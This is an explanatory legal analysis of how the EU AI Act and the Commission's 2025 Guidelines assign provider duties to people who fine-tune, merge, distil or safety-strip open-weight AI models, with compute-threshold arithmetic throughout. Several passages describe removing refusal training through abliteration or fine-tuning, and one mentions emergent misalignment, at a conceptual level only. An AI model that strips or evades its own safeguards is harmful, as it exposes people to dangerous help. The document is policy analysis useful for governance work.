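# How the EU AI Act treats original AI models and their fine-tuned or safety-stripped derivatives

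## What a derivative model is and what the Act says about it

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and image generators, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Some developers publish the weights of these models, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, change the weights and publish the result under a new name. Many people do this to teach a model a language or a speciality, or to make it fit on a laptop. Some do it to undo the training that made the model refuse harmful requests.

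The Act has no separate category for modified models. Its articles apply one set of definitions and duties to every general-purpose AI model, whatever its origin, and don't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for the result. Only two recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, deal with the consequences of a modification. Recital 97, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, reads: "These models may be further modified or fine-tuned into new models." Under recital 109, a provider's duties after a modification "should be limited to that modification or fine-tuning". Neither recital identifies the provider of the new model or sets a minimum size for the change. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, acknowledged in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that the Act sets no conditions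 under which someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. The Guidelines give the Commission's own answer, which matters a good deal in practice because the Commission alone enforces the rules on models.

### Originals and derivatives

The phrase "base model" has two meanings. Researchers use it for a model that has been through only its large first training run, so it can continue a text but has not yet been trained to follow or refuse instructions. On sites where people share models, it means whatever model someone started from to make a new version, which may be a company's finished chat model. Clearer names are *pretrained checkpoint* for the first meaning and *original model* for the second. A *derivative* is a model that someone makes by changing the weights of an original model. A *modifier* is a person or company that changes a general-purpose model without being its original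 provider or acting for that provider.

The difference between a pretrained checkpoint and a stripped chat model also matters for safety. A pretrained checkpoint has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, so it has no safety training to strip, but it is awkward to use because it has not been trained to follow instructions either. A stripped chat model follows instructions and no longer refuses harmful ones.

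People make derivatives and their near relatives in several ways:

| Kind | How someone makes it | The published file |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | Trains the original further on a smaller set of data | A full set of new weights |
| Adapter | Trains a small add-on and leaves the original's own weights alone | A small file that works only together with the original |
| Merge | Combines the weights of two or more models | A full set of new weights |
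| Quantised copy | Stores the original's weights at lower numerical precision | A smaller file that runs on cheaper hardware |
| Distilled model | Trains another model to imitate the original's outputs | The imitator's weights |
| Stripped model | Removes or disables the safety training | Usually a full set of new weights |

Modifiers strip a model's safeguards either by fine-tuning it or by abliteration, an edit to the weights after which the model largely stops refusing requests. Abliteration takes very little computation, which causes much of the legal difficulty because computing power is the main measure used in the Act and the Guidelines.

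Distilled models and adapters are borderline cases of derivative models. Distillation does not change the original's weights, so a distilled model is a derivative in the strict sense only if it began as a copy of the original. An adapter cannot perform any task on its own, so it is unclear whether publishing only an adapter counts as publishing a general-purpose AI model.

### Models, systems and providers

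The Act has separate rules for AI systems and AI models. It defines an AI system, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content, recommendations or decisions. A model is a component that, under recital 97, becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. A file of weights on a download site is therefore a model, but it becomes part of a system when someone puts it behind a chat window. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview shows that the Act's four risk levels, from banned practices down to minimal risk, classify systems, not models. One company can provide the model and another the system, and duties may then apply at both levels, according to the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* briefing.

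Several legal concepts that might have settled the status of derivatives apply only to AI systems, not to models. The Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change to an AI system that its provider did not foresee in the initial conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Models have no such assessment and no equivalent concept. The definitions of importer, distributor and deployer likewise mention only AI systems. The European Commission confirms in the FAQ of its AI Act Service Desk that the model rules regulate only providers, so a website that hosts a stripped model is not its "distributor" under the Act. If a developer uploads a model to somebody else's repository, the Guidelines treat the developer, not the host, as the provider.

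Even refusal training, which a stripped model has lost, comes up in rules for AI systems rather than models. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, added a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Its recital 12 lists refusal training among the safeguards that providers of such systems could use. The ban applies from December 2026 and is limited to AI systems and these kinds of material.

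A provider of a general-purpose AI model is a person or body that develops the model, or commissions it, and then places it on the market using its own name or trademark. Free models count as well as paid ones. Placing on the market means the first supply in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, and whether a hobbyist's free upload qualifies is disputed. The definition applies wherever the provider is located, so an American or Chinese developer that places a model on the Union market is also a provider.

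Read literally, this definition could cover every modifier who publishes commercially under a new name, or hardly any of them, depending on whether changing somebody else's model counts as "developing" one. The definition contains no threshold for that. Before the Guidelines appeared, the law firm Taylor Wessing thought that a person who fine-tunes an existing model into a new one is probably the new model's provider, though this is not explicit in the Act. Another firm, Freshfields, stressed that fine-tuning can create new models under recital 97, yet the Act has no specific obligations for those who work with other companies' models. The Commission has since taken a middle course, under which a modifier becomes a provider only after a significant change, judged mainly by the computing power used to make it.

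The remaining definitions determine which models fall under the rules. A general-purpose AI model displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic, and developers typically use about 10^23 of them to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. The rule has exceptions in both directions. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP to train it. By the same logic, a very narrow fine-tune might not count as general-purpose, but a safety-stripped model normally would, because removing refusals leaves its range of tasks intact.

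A smaller class of general-purpose models carries systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", which a model has if it is at least as capable as the leading general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to such things as public health, public security or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. In the Commission's view, safeguards do not normally take a model out of the class, because the model still presents a systemic risk after its provider mitigates it.

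The rules for counting compute can give odd results for derivatives. Under the annex to the Guidelines, the estimate for a merged model includes the compute used to train all the combined weights. Merging two separately trained models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each gives a total of 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold for the presumption, although neither parent reached it. For a distilled model, the estimate excludes the parent's training and includes only the new training and the generation of any synthetic data that the developer has not made publicly accessible. A distilled model can therefore nearly match a very capable parent in capability while its counted compute is far below the threshold.

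### Paperwork duties and safety duties

Providers of all general-purpose AI models owe the duties in Article 53. The European Commission's *Article 53* page carries the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, after the Digital Omnibus. A provider must:

- draw up technical documentation, including the training and testing process and the results of evaluations, and show it on request to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises models) or to national authorities;
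- inform companies that intend to build the model into AI systems about its capabilities and limitations;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

Article 54 also requires a provider from outside the Union to appoint a representative inside it. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from this duty and from both documentation duties if the licence allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider publishes the weights along with information on architecture and usage. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models.

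Nothing in that list requires a provider to make a model safe. The provider may have to describe how it tested the model, but it can comply fully and still publish a model that never refuses a request.

Safety duties come only from Article 55, which covers systemic-risk models. The European Commission lists them in its FAQ on the Guidelines. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The provider of a systemic-risk model must also notify the Commission.

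Under this division, the model rules do not require developers to train an open-weight model to refuse anything if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP and the Commission has not designated it. A modifier who strips the refusals from such a model therefore removes a safeguard that those rules did not require. Even if the law treated the modifier as a new provider, a modifier who released the model under an open licence would need only a copyright policy and a training summary. Who is responsible for a stripped model matters much more when the original is a systemic-risk model.

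Recital 109, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 109*, narrows the duties further. Compliance should be proportionate to the type of provider. People who develop or use models for non-professional or scientific research purposes need not comply, though the recital encourages them to do so voluntarily, and small and medium-sized companies should have simplified ways to comply. A modifier's duties should be limited to the modification. For example, the modifier can add information about the changes, including new sources of training data, to the existing technical documentation. The Guidelines apply this limit to each Article 53 duty. A modifier who has become a provider documents only the modification, and the copyright policy and training summary cover only the data used for the modification.

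This limit is sensible for an ordinary fine-tune, since the modifier knows its own data and usually cannot know the original developer's. Abliteration involves hardly any new training content, so the limit leaves almost nothing to summarise. The recital's one example also concerns documentation, and it offers no guidance on how to confine a risk assessment to a modification when the danger comes from the change and the original model's capabilities together.

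### Why it matters who made the change

Developers often release a pretrained checkpoint, then a chat version, then an update with better coding skills, and they may merge, distil or quantise the model along the way. The Commission therefore reads "model" broadly in section 2.2 of the Guidelines. A model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pretraining run, the foundational training on a large amount of data that builds general capabilities. Any later development by the provider or on its behalf belongs to the same model, whether it happens before or after the model reaches the market. A pretrained checkpoint and the chat version its provider builds from it are legally one model, even if the provider sells the chat version as a new product.

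The European Commission explains in its Service Desk FAQ why it treats every version from the same pretraining run by the same provider as one model. Small changes after release are common, larger ones often arrive under new names, and it is currently hard to distinguish changes that matter from those that do not. Treating all these versions as one model gives legal certainty "for now", but outsiders may need unpublished details of the training process to tell whether a release is legally a new model.

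A provider's duties last for the model's whole lifecycle. The provider must keep the documentation up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, must continue to assess and mitigate the risks. So if a company published a version of its own chat model without refusals, that version would count as the same model, and the company would have the same duties for it.

If an outsider downloads the company's chat model and produces exactly the same refusal-free weights, the question of whether the change is significant arises for the outsider's file but not for the company's, even though the two files could be identical. The first thing to establish about any derivative is therefore who made it, and the second is how much the model changed. Some cases are hard to classify, such as when a customer fine-tunes a model through an online service while the weights stay on the provider's servers. The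 European Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor there. With open-weight models, that factor points towards the person who downloaded them.

The lifecycle rule is practical, but the Act's text gives it little support. Recitals 114 and 115 refer to measures along a model's entire lifecycle without explaining where one model ends and the next begins. Recital 97 allows for "new models" through fine-tuning, but the distinction between a provider's own fine-tuning and anyone else's comes from the Commission, not the recital.

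### Legal weight and dates

The articles of the Act are binding law. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent legal information site, states the usual rule that a recital has no binding force by itself, but courts and authorities use it to interpret the articles. The Guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission will still base its enforcement on the Guidelines, while assessing each case individually, and it may amend or withdraw them. Almost everything specific to derivatives comes from recitals and the Guidelines, so a court could read the definition of "provider" differently.

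The Commission published the Guidelines on 18 July 2025, and the duties of model providers began to apply on 2 August 2025. For models already on the market by then, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under the lifecycle rule, this grace period can also cover a version that the same provider releases today, if it comes from the same pretraining run as one of those models.

The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, and request measures such as recalling a model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August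 2026.

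## The Commission's view: a modifier becomes a provider mainly through computing power

Recital 97 leaves open when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. Under section 3.2 of the European Commission's Guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission relies by analogy on the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, under which a product "may be considered as a new product" after important changes that aim to alter its original performance, purpose or type.

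On paper, any one of these three properties is enough, so a modification that raised systemic risk without changing the model's abilities would qualify. But the Guidelines do not define "significant", and the law firm DLA Piper remarks on this vagueness in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Instead, the Commission gives what it calls an indicative criterion, which is that the modifier used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

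### The criterion in numbers

The annex to the Guidelines gives a formula for estimating training compute. For some dense language models, in which every parameter is used to process every piece of text, compute is approximately 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and a third of that is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

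A modifier who further trains all the weights has the same P as the original developer, so P cancels out. The modifier then meets the criterion only by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer, which here means more than 5 trillion. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^6) = 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP.

| Change to the 70-billion-parameter model | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the threshold | Time on one H100 chip |
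|---|---|---|---|
| Training on 5 trillion tokens | 2.1 × 10^24 | The threshold itself | About 1.2 million hours |
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10^19 | One 50,000th | About 24 hours |
| Weight edit such as abliteration (assumed cost) | 1 × 10^17 | About one 20-millionth | Less than 4 minutes |

The times are based on the European Commission's assumptions that the H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second and that training achieves about half of that. They are total chip-hours, because a model of this size needs several chips at once.

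The figure of 10^17 FLOP for the weight edit is an assumption. Abliterating a model means running a set of prompts through it and then adjusting the weights. Running text through a model takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so 10^17 FLOP is enough for about 700,000 tokens of prompts. Even if the edit took a thousand times as much compute, it would use only 1/21,000 of the threshold.

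The gap is even wider for the largest models. If the original took more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a third of that is more than 10^25, the systemic-risk threshold. To meet the criterion, a modifier would have to use as much compute as the developer of a new systemic-risk model. Hardly anyone outside the leading AI companies could become a provider by modifying such a model, even though the safety duties apply to these models.

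The annex also allows estimates to be off by 30%. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that puts the threshold anywhere between about 1.5 × 10^24 and 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That margin could decide a close case, but stripping a model's safeguards takes far less compute than even the lower figure.

### When the original's compute is unknown

Some developers release weights without disclosing how much compute they used. The European Commission has fallback thresholds for modifiers who can neither reasonably know nor estimate that figure. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, about 3.3 × 10^22. According to *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, the threshold is quite high and few modifications should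 meet it for now.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters, so the missing figure is usually the number of training tokens. If the developer has published that number, the modifier can use the formula and the fallback does not apply. If the developer has not, the threshold for the 70-billion-parameter model drops about 63-fold, from 2.1 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The modifier would then become a provider after training the same model on about 79 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion.

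Not knowing how much compute the original model took can also help the modifier, because the fallback threshold may be higher than the one based on the true figure. For example, the Commission might designate as a systemic-risk model one that took only 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A third of that is 10^24 FLOP, but the fallback is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than the original training took.

The Commission could defend the low fallback for ordinary models as a cautious default that modifiers can avoid by making a reasonable estimate. The low fallback makes no difference to safety stripping, because a weight edit of 10^17 FLOP is only about 1/330,000 of the lower fallback.

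### What the new provider owes

Below the threshold, a modifier normally has no duties under the rules for models. Above it, the duties depend on whether the original is a systemic-risk model. If it is not, the modifier must meet the Article 53 duties for the modification alone and, if based outside the Union, appoint a representative under Article 54. The exemptions for free and open-source models can reduce these duties further.

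If the original is a systemic-risk model, the European Commission presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too. The modifier then takes on all the Article 55 safety duties. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks, stating, to two significant figures, the amount of compute that triggered the notification and explaining how it estimated this.

The Guidelines apply recital 109's limit to Article 53 but not to Article 55. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, the working draft of April 2025, explicitly required the modifier to repeat the systemic-risk assessment for the modified model, using any available information about the original. The final text omits that sentence but still requires compliance with the systemic-risk duties, without narrowing them.

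Someone who modifies a systemic-risk model using just under a third of the original model's training compute may therefore have no obligations, while someone who uses just over a third must carry out a full safety assessment of a model that somebody else largely built.

### Why the Commission chose computing power

The Commission's main reason is proportionality. On its summary page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission calls its approach pragmatic because people who make minor changes do not have to comply. A Commission spokesperson, quoted by the technology news site The Stack in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, pointed out that many businesses in the Union do not develop their own general-purpose models. If every fine-tune made the modifier a provider, those businesses would need copyright policies and training summaries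 for routine adaptations.

Training compute is also fairly easy for providers to estimate, and it combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples into one figure. The European Commission makes this argument for its 10^23 rule of thumb and uses the same measure for modifications. An easy estimate matters when many small companies have to work out their own status. The Commission admits that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities. In the April draft, the AI Office added that benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do, were still too immature to provide reliable criteria.

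The Commission set the threshold as a fraction of the original model's training compute so that it would treat small and large models equally. Training on a trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP for a 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP for a 70-billion-parameter one. Under a fixed threshold of 10^23 FLOP, only the person modifying the larger model would become a provider, although both used the same amount of data. If both original models were trained on 15 trillion tokens, each modifier used one fifteenth of the original compute, so neither would become a provider under the one-third criterion.

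The one-third threshold treats models of different sizes equally, but not models trained on different amounts of data. One model in the European Commission's annex has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so a modifier would need more than 12 trillion tokens to pass the threshold. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, so a modifier would need just over 1.1 trillion. Modifiers of small models trained on very large amounts of data can therefore do more training before they count as providers.

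The Commission gives three reasons for placing duties on those who make modifications above the threshold. It expects such a modification to change the model's properties enough to interest authorities and the companies that build on the model, and to involve a significant amount of data, which matters for copyright. For a systemic-risk model, it also expects a change in risk that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen. These are good reasons for duties after a large modification, but they do not show that a small one leaves systemic risk unchanged. That conclusion would require compute to be a good indicator of risk as well as capability, which the Commission does not argue.

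The Guidelines also cite no experiment to support the fraction itself. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) offers some evidence for a lower one. It reports that fine-tuning improves a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it reaches 14.4% of the initial training compute. On that basis, it recommends counting fine-tuning above 15% towards the threshold in Executive Order 14110, a former US order on AI. The paper addresses when to add fine-tuning to a model's total compute, not who should be the provider, so the two fractions are not directly comparable.

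Their evidence also partly supports the Commission. Pistillo and Villalobos note the general view that fine-tuning usually does little for a model's general capabilities, though it can greatly improve narrow skills. They compare three families of fine-tuned models with their originals, including Minerva, which was trained further on mathematics. In every case, the fine-tuning took less than 10% of the original compute. A threshold of a third fits reasonably well if "capabilities" means general ability, but much less well if a large gain in one dangerous skill counts as a significant change.

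### What changed after the April 2025 draft

The AI Office, which drafted the Guidelines for the Commission, consulted on the earlier version from 22 April to 22 May 2025. Both versions use a third, but of different quantities:

| Question | Draft of April 2025 | Final text of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for ordinary general-purpose models | Fixed: a third of 10^22, about 3 × 10^21 FLOP | A third of the original's own compute |
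| Threshold for systemic-risk models | Fixed: a third of 10^25, about 3 × 10^24 FLOP | A third of the original's own compute |
| Effect of passing the threshold | The modifier is presumably a provider | An indicative sign that the modifier is a provider |
| Original below 10^25, total after modification above it | Systemic-risk duties for a modifier who knows or should know the original's compute | No express rule |
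| Large modifications by the original provider | Can create a distinct model | Always the same model |

The switch from a fixed figure in the draft to a fraction in the final text has a large effect on the threshold for modifiers, although a law firm's comparison, Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), describes the threshold as unchanged. Someone who modified the 70-billion-parameter model would have become a provider under the draft after training on about 8 billion tokens, but under the final text it takes 5 trillion, about 630 times as many.

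The Commission also raised its rule of thumb for what counts as a general-purpose model from 10^22 FLOP in the draft to 10^23, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission explains that several of the models behind the lower figure came from academic groups and research non-profits, and that it considered those models unrepresentative of the ones the Act should cover. The lower fallback threshold for modifiers depends on this figure, so it is also ten times higher than it would have been under the draft.

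In the draft, the AI Office also said it assumed, "as of today", that no downstream modification significantly changes systemic risk. Taken literally, this covers safety-stripped models too. The final text omits the assumption and says only that few modifications may currently meet the compute criterion. This leaves open whether a small modification can change the risk.

The Commission appears not to have revised the Guidelines since publishing them, although it has promised to review them as technology and the market develop. In May 2026, the download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) listed only the text of 18 July 2025, and in August the Swedish version of the page still offered the same documents. A law firm's update, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), dates the Guidelines to both 28 April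 2026 and 18 July 2026, but these dates are probably mistakes because it describes the same 10^23 threshold and no new rule for modifiers.

### "Indicative" or "specifically when"

The Commission has described the compute criterion in two ways. The Guidelines describe it as indicative and say that a case-by-case assessment is always necessary. But the Commission's FAQ on the Guidelines says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. That wording makes the criterion a condition for becoming a provider rather than a sign of a significant change, although the same FAQ also says that assessment is case by case. The Commission's other FAQ, on the AI Act Service Desk, keeps the word "indicative" and sets out the fallback thresholds.

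If using a third of the original model's training compute is a condition for becoming a provider, nobody becomes one by abliterating a model, because that takes far less compute. But if the threshold is only an indication, the Commission can still find that stripping a model significantly changed its systemic risk.

Commentators also disagree. The Stack reported that modifiers come under the rules only if they pass a third. Technology's Legal Edge says a significant change can generally be presumed at a third, and Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) treats a third as enough to create a new model. Neither reading rules out a significant change below a third. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a practical guide from artificialintelligenceact.eu, puts the qualitative test first. Under that test, duties shift when a model changes significantly in generality, capabilities or systemic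 risk, which may happen through fine-tuning.

The Guidelines somewhat support the stricter reading. The European Commission expressly allows exceptions in both directions to the 10^23 rule of thumb, but it includes no such clause for modifications. A footnote on notification also leaves small modifications out of the events that can currently create a presumption of high-impact capabilities. It lists only passing 10^25 FLOP and using enough compute to pass the one-third threshold when modifying a model that already has such capabilities.

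The footnote is weaker evidence than it seems because Annex A.1 counts the compute used to train existing weights towards a model's cumulative compute. A safety-stripped copy of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP therefore also exceeds 10^25 FLOP, no matter who edited it. The footnote concerns when a provider must notify the Commission and does not establish who the provider is.

On balance, the indicative reading is better. The main test is whether a significant change has occurred, and there would be little reason to include systemic risk separately in that test if compute decided every case. The Guidelines are also the Commission's formal statement of its position, while the FAQ is a summary for companies. But the FAQ probably shows more realistically how the Commission expects the rule to work, and a small company checking its legal position is more likely to read the summary than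 the annex.

### Hard cases and loopholes

The Guidelines do not specify whether the computing power used for successive modifications is added together. Suppose one person trains the 70-billion-parameter model in two rounds of 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP each. Each round is below the threshold of 2.1 × 10^24, but together they reach 3 × 10^24. The Commission could add them together by analogy with the lifecycle rule, which treats all later work by the same provider as part of one model. But it has stated that rule only for providers, and this modifier is not yet a provider.

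Computing power is harder to add up when different people modify a model in turn. If five people each take over the previous person's derivative and spend 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP on it, they add 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP in total, more than the original training took. Yet none of them becomes a provider if each contribution is measured separately against the original. Treating the latest derivative as the "original" for the next person makes the threshold even harder to reach, because it rises at every step and is already 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP after the first. The case-by-case assessment lets the Commission deal with deliberate splitting by one company, but it is less suited to a series of strangers. The question hardly matters for safety stripping, since someone would have to make about 21 million weight edits to reach the threshold.

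**What counts as compute.** Under Annex A.1, the European Commission counts training compute differently for each class of model. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For a systemic-risk model, it counts the cumulative compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. But compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data does not count, so a modifier near the threshold could apparently lower its total by publishing the data. Compute used for evaluations, red-teaming and experiments that only inform the developers does not count either.

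Merging two models' weights takes almost no compute. The compute used to train both models counts towards the merged model's total, but the Guidelines do not explain how much of it belongs to "the modification". If the two models were trained with equal compute, the modification would amount to 100% of the original's compute if the second model's training counts, and close to zero if only the merging does.

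Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and an outsider spends another 2 × 10^24 modifying it. The outsider is below the one-third threshold of 3 × 10^24, so under the criterion the original developer remains the only provider. But the modified model's cumulative compute is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, above the 10^25 threshold at which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities. This result is an inference from Annex A.1, which counts the training behind any existing weights that a developer builds on. The Commission does not discuss the case in the final Guidelines.

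The draft contained a rule for this case. The AI Office wanted a modifier who knew or should have known the original model's compute to take on the systemic-risk duties once the total passed 10^25 FLOP. Otherwise, it reasoned, nobody would have assessed the systemic risk, since the original provider had no duty to do so. That reason is still sound, and the final text does not explain why the Commission left the rule out. The Commission could argue that the rule was unnecessary because the presumption comes from Article 51 itself, and a move from the ordinary class into the systemic-risk class is a strong example of a significant change in systemic risk. That argument works only if the one-third criterion is indicative, because if it is a condition, a model could be presumed to have systemic risk without any provider having to assess that risk.

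Pistillo and Villalobos describe techniques that reduce training compute and so weaken any threshold based on it. Reusing an existing model to train another, for example through distillation, can reduce training compute by up to about tenfold. Adding parameters to a trained model can save 20% to 76%. A model trained with about 100 times less compute can usually make up for it by using 100 to 1,000 times more compute than is optimal when it answers a question.

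The Guidelines partly address this problem by counting existing weights towards the total, which covers an expanded model. They do not count the training of a distilled model's parent. They also exclude the compute used when users run the model, so a modifier who improves a model's results by letting it run longer on each answer adds nothing to the total.

### What the Commission can reply

The Commission could not close the loopholes by lowering the fraction, because a threshold low enough to include stripped models would also include harmless fine-tunes. Even at the 15% that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed for a different purpose, the threshold for the 70-billion-parameter model would be about 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or some 22,500 times the compute of a fine-tune on 100 million tokens. Including a weight edit of 10^17 FLOP would require a fraction below one 60-millionth. A harmless fine-tune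 on 100 million tokens takes about 420 times as much compute as the edit, so at that fraction everyone who fine-tuned a model on company documents or a regional language would also be a provider.

A legislature could avoid this by giving small derivatives their own legal status. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. As Pistillo and Villalobos describe it, the bill also had a "covered model derivative" category, which included unmodified copies and copies with other changes after training. The Commission cannot create such a category through guidelines, because it can only interpret the Act's definition of "provider".

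The European Commission's best reply is that the compute criterion was never meant to detect dangerous changes. The criterion spares ordinary modifiers with little downside, and the Commission calls it "primarily forward-looking" because modifiers may use much more compute in the future. For a small but dangerous change, the Commission can fall back on the significant-change test and look at the model's behaviour or risk, or it can turn to the original provider. To pursue the modifier, it would have to treat someone as a provider who used about a 20-millionth of the compute given in its own FAQ. The Guidelines leave room for that decision, but the modifier could fairly object that the Commission had told the public something else.

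## The view that removing safeguards is itself a significant change

The Commission could rely on the wording of its own test to treat someone who makes a small weight edit as a provider, because the test lists systemic risk as an alternative to generality and capabilities. A model stripped of its safeguards may have the same abilities as the original, but it carries out harmful requests that the original refused. On this view, if that significantly changes the systemic risk, whoever stripped the model is a provider, however little computation the edit took.

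Other passages in the Guidelines also fit this reading, especially those that describe the one-third compute criterion as indicative and require case-by-case assessment. The European Commission chose the criterion because it expects modifications of that size to change a model significantly, but some smaller ones could do so too. The Blue Guide's words "aiming to modify" also fit, because someone who abliterates a model wants it to perform differently on requests that its developer trained it to refuse. The law firm CMS likewise treats significant change as the core test and the compute criterion as a rule of thumb.

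Parts of the text also weaken this view. "Only if" states a necessary condition, so the Commission has not said that every significant change makes the modifier a provider. One of the Commission's reasons for safety duties, that the original provider could not have foreseen the change in risk, also fits badly, because the developer of an open-weight model can easily foresee that someone will strip its safeguards. The Act also ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, which stripping may leave unchanged, so it is disputed whether stripping changes systemic risk in the legal sense.

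### Hacker and Holweg's hybrid test

Hacker and Holweg (2026) give the most detailed version of the risk-based view in *The regulation of fine-tuning*. They were responding to the April 2025 draft of the Guidelines, but their argument starts from the Act. Under Article 25, someone who substantially modifies a high-risk AI system can become subject to a provider's duties. The Act has no equivalent article for models, so Hacker and Holweg propose applying Article 25 to them by analogy, in the light of recital 109.

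Hacker and Holweg give three reasons for reading recital 109 as covering outsiders who modify a model. First, the original developer often knows nothing about the fine-tuning, so it makes little sense to give it the resulting duties. Second, the recital mentions value chain obligations, which would be pointless if it concerned only the original provider. Third, without this reading, someone could fine-tune a systemic-risk model on hate speech and nobody would have to assess the result, since the modifier would not be a provider and the original provider did not make the change. They accept that the opposite reading cannot be ruled out.

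They then compare three ways of separating substantial from insubstantial modifications. A purely risk-based rule would treat every fine-tune as potentially substantial until tests showed that the risks had not materially changed. This suits the logic of the Act, but many companies that fine-tune models could not do the testing. A pure compute threshold is simple and predictable, but it misses small changes with large effects. One example is emergent misalignment, in which a little fine-tuning makes a model behave badly in unexpected ways. Hacker and Holweg prefer a combination that they call the compute and consequence scanning test. It works roughly as follows:

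1. If the change involves training, the modifier compares the compute used with the one-third threshold. Above the threshold, the modifier is a provider unless extensive evidence points the other way.
2. Below the threshold, the modifier scans for consequences. The scan comes from Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, an engineering method for listing the ways a product could fail and ranking them by severity, likelihood and ease of detection. If the scan reveals a major new or amplified risk, the modifier is a provider despite the low compute.
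3. The kind of risk determines the duties. A significant change in any risk relevant under the Act brings the duties of Articles 53 and 54. The safety duties of Article 55 apply only if the change relates to systemic risk.

The edit to the abliterated 70-billion-parameter model from the compute examples is far below the compute threshold, so whether it counts as a significant change depends on the scan. The obvious failure is that the model gives someone working help with a dangerous task that the original would have refused. The severity depends on how much knowledge of such tasks the original model contains. The failure is very likely, because the edit makes the model comply by default, and hard to detect, because people can run the weights on their own machines where nobody else sees the answers. For a highly capable original, this looks like a major risk.

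Hacker and Holweg reach the same result in general terms, writing that jailbreaks which change or bypass the weights responsible for refusals "typically qualify as substantial modifications", and that using little compute does not exempt them. If the scan reveals any major increase in risk, significance "must be presumed". This presumption is strong but not automatic, because the scan must still take place. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) condenses the proposal into two lists, placing jailbreaking among substantial modifications and minor fine-tuning among non-substantial ones. The lists are easier to apply, but they leave out the scan, whose results can make even a minor fine-tune count as substantial.

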